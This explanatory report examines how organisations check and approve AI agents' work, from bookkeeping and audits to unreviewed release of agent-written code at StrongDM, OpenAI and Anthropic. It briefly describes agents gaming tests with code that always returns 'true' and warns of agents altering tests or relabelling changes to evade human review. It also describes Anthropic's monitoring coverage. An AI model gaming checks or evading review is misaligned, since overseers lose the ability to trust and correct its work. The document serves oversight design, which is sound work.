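| Tax to reclaim | £200 | |
| Owed to the supplier | | £1,200 |

If the agent puts the £1,000 under repairs instead of equipment, the entry still balances, but the shop's profit for the year comes out too low. The entry would also balance if the shelves had never arrived.

Accountants divide the steps of recording a transaction among different holders. In a shop, an AI agent would enter the transaction, and a bookkeeper would compare it with the invoice and the delivery note. The finance manager would then post it to the ledger, the company's permanent record of its transactions. To correct a posted entry, accountants add a second one that reverses it, so the ledger shows both the mistake and the correction. Each month, somebody else would reconcile the ledger with the bank statement. This would reveal a payment missing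 from the ledger, but not a purchase of shelves recorded in the wrong account.

The agent's login should let it draft entries but not post them. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), advice from a professional body for chartered accountants, recommends similar limits on access. It also recommends that companies make agents' decisions traceable and name someone responsible for each agent's access, actions and results. These measures are sensible, but they do not by themselves separate the duties. If the finance manager is responsible for the agent and also posts its entries, the same person is responsible for both entering and posting the transaction. The shop should make the bookkeeper's manager or the operations manager responsible for the agent instead.

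An outside audit also includes a check on the auditors' own work. When a firm audits a company listed on a stock exchange, one partner leads the audit team and signs the report. International standards also require a quality reviewer from outside the team. The reviewer examines the team's most important judgements and the evidence for them. One such judgement might be whether the company's unsold stock is worth the amount in its accounts. The lead partner may not date the report until the reviewer has finished.

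The quality reviewer does not repeat the audit, so the review costs far less than a second audit but can miss routine errors. This kind of review suits work in which a few judgements matter much more than the rest. If the audit team used AI software to choose which transactions to test, the reviewer should ask what kinds the software left out. The reviewer should also look at some of the original documents, because a summary from the same software may leave out the same things.

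### Research that is correct but not good enough

Research is harder to check than accounts or legal citations because its results can be accurate and still not answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. In the main runs, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and further computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would.

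The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. They also supplied code to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A checker who recalculated the figures would probably have found few errors.

Both authors still rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and given up on them too early. In one paper, the agents tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The author called this "a huge leap". In the terms used for the refund rule, the agents' results would pass verification, but their conclusions would fail validation.

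The AI reviewers noticed much of this. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the agents never accepted a draft, and their final criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. But serious objections were mixed with minor ones in a long list, and the agents gave them similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient of three outside review tools. The checking produced useful findings, but the producers were free to decide what to do about them. Someone with authority over the project should have been able to stop the writing and demand a new experiment.

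The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' versions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

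Mathematics allows a stronger check, because software such as Lean can verify proofs. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, it also recorded who produced the arguments separately from who was responsible for them. The arguments came from an AI model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, and that they take responsibility for the proofs being correct. The company does not claim human authorship, because it says that would misrepresent how the results came about.

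OpenAI followed this in October 2026 with 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A mathematician reviewing a manuscript with a machine-checked proof can skip the individual steps, but still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result is new and interesting. Somebody has to follow the argument in the manuscripts without machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

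If judging each manuscript took two days, all 722 would take one expert 1,444 working days, or more than six years. Mathematicians will probably have to choose which to read, and a machine-checked proof makes a manuscript much quicker to judge. OpenAI's promise to take responsibility for its proofs is useful, but it comes from the producer, like a contributor's signature on code for the Linux kernel. Other mathematicians still have to decide whether to accept the results and build on them.

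## Releasing work that no person has reviewed

Software starts to affect customers as soon as a company releases it, whereas OpenAI's manuscripts can go unread for years without harming anybody. Agents now write more software than people can read, so companies have to decide which AI-generated work may go into use after automatic checks alone. If nobody decides, unread work builds up anyway. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review.

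### How StrongDM replaced review

In July 2025, three staff at StrongDM, which makes security software, formed a team to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, gives the team's two rules: people must not write the code, and they must not review it. McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement.

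Ordinary tests did not work well enough. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always answered "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe a whole task that a user wants to complete, and often stores them outside the code, like the hidden tests described earlier. An AI model can then judge the results. The team measures success by what it calls satisfaction:

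satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

A percentage makes sense for StrongDM because much of its software contains AI agents, which may behave differently each time. It is less suitable for the refund rule. Suppose the shop tries the rule on 1,000 returns and the judging model accepts 970 of the results, a satisfaction of 97%. The 30 failures might include every three-for-two order in the trial. The model can also be wrong. If 60 refunds were incorrect and the model accepted 30 of them, the shop would still see 97%.

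StrongDM's team also built working copies of outside services that its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and cause failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But the copies have to behave like the originals. If the shop's copy of its payment system never sent a refund request twice, no scenario would reveal that the new rule pays the refund twice when that happens.

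StrongDM's *Factory* site says the team reserves human effort for deciding what the software is for and correcting the system as a whole. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios catch what human reviewers would have caught.

### OpenAI's agent-built product

A team at OpenAI has also made human review optional, but for a product with less at stake. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team spent five months building an internal product in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line. The team began with three engineers and has grown to seven. It merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with about a million lines of code. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers have used the product.

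At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading the million lines would have taken 2,500 hours, or about 38 hours a week for each of three engineers over the five months. The engineers instead have Codex review its own changes, ask other agents for reviews, and revise until no agent reviewer requests more changes. Agents often merge their own pull requests.

Much of the checking depends on fixed rules. The engineers divided the program into layers and allowed each layer to use only certain others. Automatic tools, which Codex also wrote, reject code that breaks this rule and give the agent instructions for fixing it. Codex can also start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it and read its records of errors and speed.

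| Role | StrongDM | OpenAI's team |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Agents, working from specifications and scenarios | Agents, working from engineers' prompts |
| Verification | Scenarios, with an AI model as judge | Tests, analysis tools and agent reviewers; people may also review |
| Validation | People specify the intent | People turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes |
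| Integration | Not described | Agents, which often merge their own work |
| Sign-off | Not described | No named approver described |

The team lets few checks block a merge, and often reruns a test that fails intermittently instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may be true of an internal product whose developers can repair it the same day, but not of refunds that the shop has already paid.

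Quality also took work to maintain. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They now write their preferences as rules. Agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo does not know whether the design of such a program will stay coherent over several years, and warns against assuming the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment.

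*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on this account on Martin Fowler's website, suggests a more modest aim for the harness, the set of rules, tests and tools around an agent. A good harness, it argues, should direct human attention to where it matters most, but need not eliminate it.

### What AI laboratories report about their own work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The figures in this part all come from the companies, and no outsider has confirmed them.

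Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The company's leaders had earlier estimated 90% or more, which included scripts and experiments. Neither figure measures how much of the code people checked.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and says human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic also found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its claude.ai service.

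Catching a third of those bugs would have been a real improvement, since they had all got past Anthropic's checks at the time. But the automatic review would have missed the other two thirds. The analysis also leaves out bugs that people caught before release, so it can't show whether Claude could replace human reviewers.

#### What "leads" means

Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led" in August 2026 at 26%, but a person still supervised and approved that work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the six-level scale behind the figure, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

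Anthropic built the measurement from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

When an organisation runs thousands of agents, people can end up reviewing very little of their work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automatic monitors check every action before it takes effect, and they blocked about one decision in 47,000. Other software examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people see roughly one in every one or two million through this route. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they would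 probably not flag an agent that wrote an incorrect refund rule.

Anthropic may reduce supervision further. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, as saying Anthropic is at step 3 on his scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, people manage by exception and rely on automatic reviews and on control over what the agents receive. At step 4, AI starts most of the agents.

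OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The figure comes from an AI classifier and covers six months of use by OpenAI's researchers. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, but the figure suggests that many good results depended on somebody watching while the agent worked. A company that stopped reviewing finished work and watching the agents would lose both chances to correct them. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to deploy systems.

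### The case for no longer reading every line

Robert C. Martin's book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code that other people can read. On 23 July 2026 he posted that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents" (quoted in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). He said this was the only way to benefit from the agents' productivity. Instead, he put the agents under what he called extreme constraints, including several kinds of tests, quality metrics and mutation testing, and said he had very high confidence in the results.

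*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a developer who started in 1981, describes how the post divided programmers. Some insisted on reading every line, while others called reading code a bad habit. The developer sided with Martin.

Martin had made a similar argument in April, when he proposed measuring properties such as the size of each part of a program and how the parts depend on one another. In Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)*, the author's first reaction was that people still had to read the code, but the author then admitted to not reading every line either. If a reviewer only skims a change before approving it, the organisation may lose less than it thinks by removing the review.

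Seemann also wondered at first how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then reflected that reading code had never been a reliable way to know. Research suggests that review is one of the better ways to find bugs, but it still misses some. He compares AI-generated code to self-driving cars, which need only be better than human drivers. He sees no inherent barrier to software production run entirely by AI, though he does not claim that it is already better than production by humans.

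Review also limits output, because it is one of the "weak links" described earlier. Anthropic makes the same point with Amdahl's law, the equivalent rule in computing. Suppose a change takes six hours to write, two to review, and two to plan and release. An agent that writes eight times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to 4.75, so the company works about 2.1 times as fast. Also dropping the review cuts the total to 2.75 hours, or about 3.6 times as fast. If the company kept the full review, even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

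Martin's experience since then has been mixed. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a post from 19 August in which Martin still barely looked at the code but described controlling the agents as "a lot of hard, focussed work". He was running the program himself and having agents diagnose faults, repair them, audit the repairs and fix what the audit found. By October, Seemann reported that Martin had "walked back on his harness use". Seemann does not explain what Martin changed, so he may have pulled back on his constraints rather than started reading code again. Either way, Martin's confidence in July is not enough reason for a company to copy the method he used then.

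### The case for keeping a human reviewer

Stricter tests don't solve the problem of intent. Seemann, who favours writing tests before code, says the most common mistake in that method is leaving out a test, because the programmer may not notice that it is missing. In the shop, the missing test could be for a three-for-two order, which the finance manager is more likely to think of than the agent.

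People who stop reading the work can also lose the ability to step in. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says there is now no real choice but to have one copy of Astra, OpenAI's leading model, read the output of another. If both copies get a problem wrong, the company needs someone who still understands the code well enough to notice. Reading every line is one way for people to keep that understanding, and comprehension audits could check whether they still have it.

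Somebody also has to answer for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not prepared for it. Seemann expects courts to look for a person to hold responsible whatever the process was, and the person who signed off on the release is an obvious candidate. His earlier article, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), gives the example of James Robert Liang, an engineer imprisoned for his part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That case involved deliberate deception and no AI, so it shows that a court may punish an individual engineer for an organisation's conduct, but not that a developer would go to prison for an agent's mistake.

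Seemann separates errors that a company can put right, such as a wrongly applied discount for which a shop can apologise and compensate the customer, from those it can't, such as a fatal dose of radiation. He also doubts that naming a responsible person will make people careful. His example is Tesla's self-driving system, which Denmark's traffic authority approved in June 2026 on condition that the driver stays responsible and pays attention. He predicts that people will "play the odds". An approver who signs for unread code every day may come to do the same.

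According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request. The guidelines cite security and the need for human responsibility.

*the final bottleneck* points out that a team can keep human review without letting the queue grow by slowing the flow of work. Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people it does not already trust. A company could likewise limit how many changes each agent may open, though this would leave some of the agents' capacity unused.

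### When release without review is defensible

Seemann's distinction leads to a practical rule. Reviewing a kind of change is worth the cost if

*f* × *c* × *L* > *R*

where *f* is the share of changes that are still faulty after the automatic checks, *c* is the share of those faults that a reviewer would catch, *L* is the average loss from a fault and *R* is the cost of one review. With invented figures for two kinds of change in the shop:

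| Kind of change | *f* | *c* | *L* | Loss avoided per review | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling in product descriptions | 1% | 70% | £20 | £0.14 | £4 |
| Refund calculations | 5% | 70% | £10,000 | £350 | £80 |

The shop should review every change to refunds but can release spelling corrections without review. The rule works only for losses that the shop can afford, because an average hides a rare but disastrous loss. Whatever the formula gives, a person needs to review work that could injure someone or bankrupt the company, as well as court filings and other work that the law requires a person to check.

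The hardest number to estimate is *f*. Before dropping review, the shop could have a person review 300 spelling changes that passed the automatic checks. If the reviewer finds no faults, the share of changes with a fault this reviewer could catch is probably below 1%, because a true share of 1% would produce 300 clean reviews only about 5% of the time. If the reviewer catches only 70% of faults, the limit for all faults rises to about 1.4%. After only 30 clean reviews, the share with a fault this reviewer could catch might still be nearly 10%.

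A low fault rate is not enough on its own. These conditions should all hold:

| Condition | How the shop could meet it for spelling corrections |
|---|---|
| The shop can afford an unnoticed error and undo its effects | It can restore the old text, and no customer loses money. Prices, sizes and safety warnings stay outside the arrangement |
| The agent does not control the checks | A member of staff decides what a correction may alter, and the agent cannot edit that rule |
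| Software decides which changes qualify | The release software accepts edits to the description text and sends anything else to a person |
| A trial shows that reviewers add little | The 300 reviews found nothing that mattered |
| Somebody would notice a fault quickly | Customers can report a wrong description, and a person reads the reports every day |
| A named person has approved this kind of release | The marketing manager signs for up to 50 corrections a day for three months |

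The third condition matters because agents would otherwise judge their own work. OpenAI's agents, for instance, ask a person for help only when a task requires judgement, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may not recognise that judgement is needed. A list of permitted files is a cruder check, but it is much harder for an agent to get around by argument.

The last condition still requires sign-off. Nobody approves each correction individually, but the marketing manager has accepted the risk for the whole group, up to a stated limit. The approval expires so that somebody has to look at the results before renewing it.

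OpenAI's internal product meets the first of these conditions reasonably well. Releasing StrongDM's product without review is harder to defend, because a fault in security software could let an intruder steal a customer's data, and fixing the fault later would not undo the theft. StrongDM would need to publish how many serious faults its scenarios miss before a cautious customer could accept the scenarios as a substitute for review.

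### Signs that should end it

The shop should go on reviewing a random sample after it stops reviewing everything. Suppose it releases 200 spelling corrections a month and a person reads 20 of them. If a tenth of the corrections became faulty and the reader caught 70% of the faults, the sample would reveal the problem within a month about 77% of the time. If only 2% were faulty, it would do so about 25% of the time, so the shop also needs to watch for other signs:

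- A serious fault reaches customers, and a reviewer would probably have caught it.
- The automatic checks keep passing while complaints or repairs increase.
- An agent alters a test, or splits or relabels a change so that it avoids human review.
- Nobody on the team can predict what the software will do in a new case.
- Staff spend more and more of their week cleaning up, as OpenAI's engineers did on Fridays.
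- The agents have started doing work that the approval did not cover.

Any of these should return the work to human review straight away, before anyone has established the cause. Someone other than the person who approved the arrangement should also be able to stop it, because the approver may be reluctant to admit that it has failed. A new model or a substantial change to the agent's instructions should also end the arrangement, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the 300 clean reviews were of a different agent's work.
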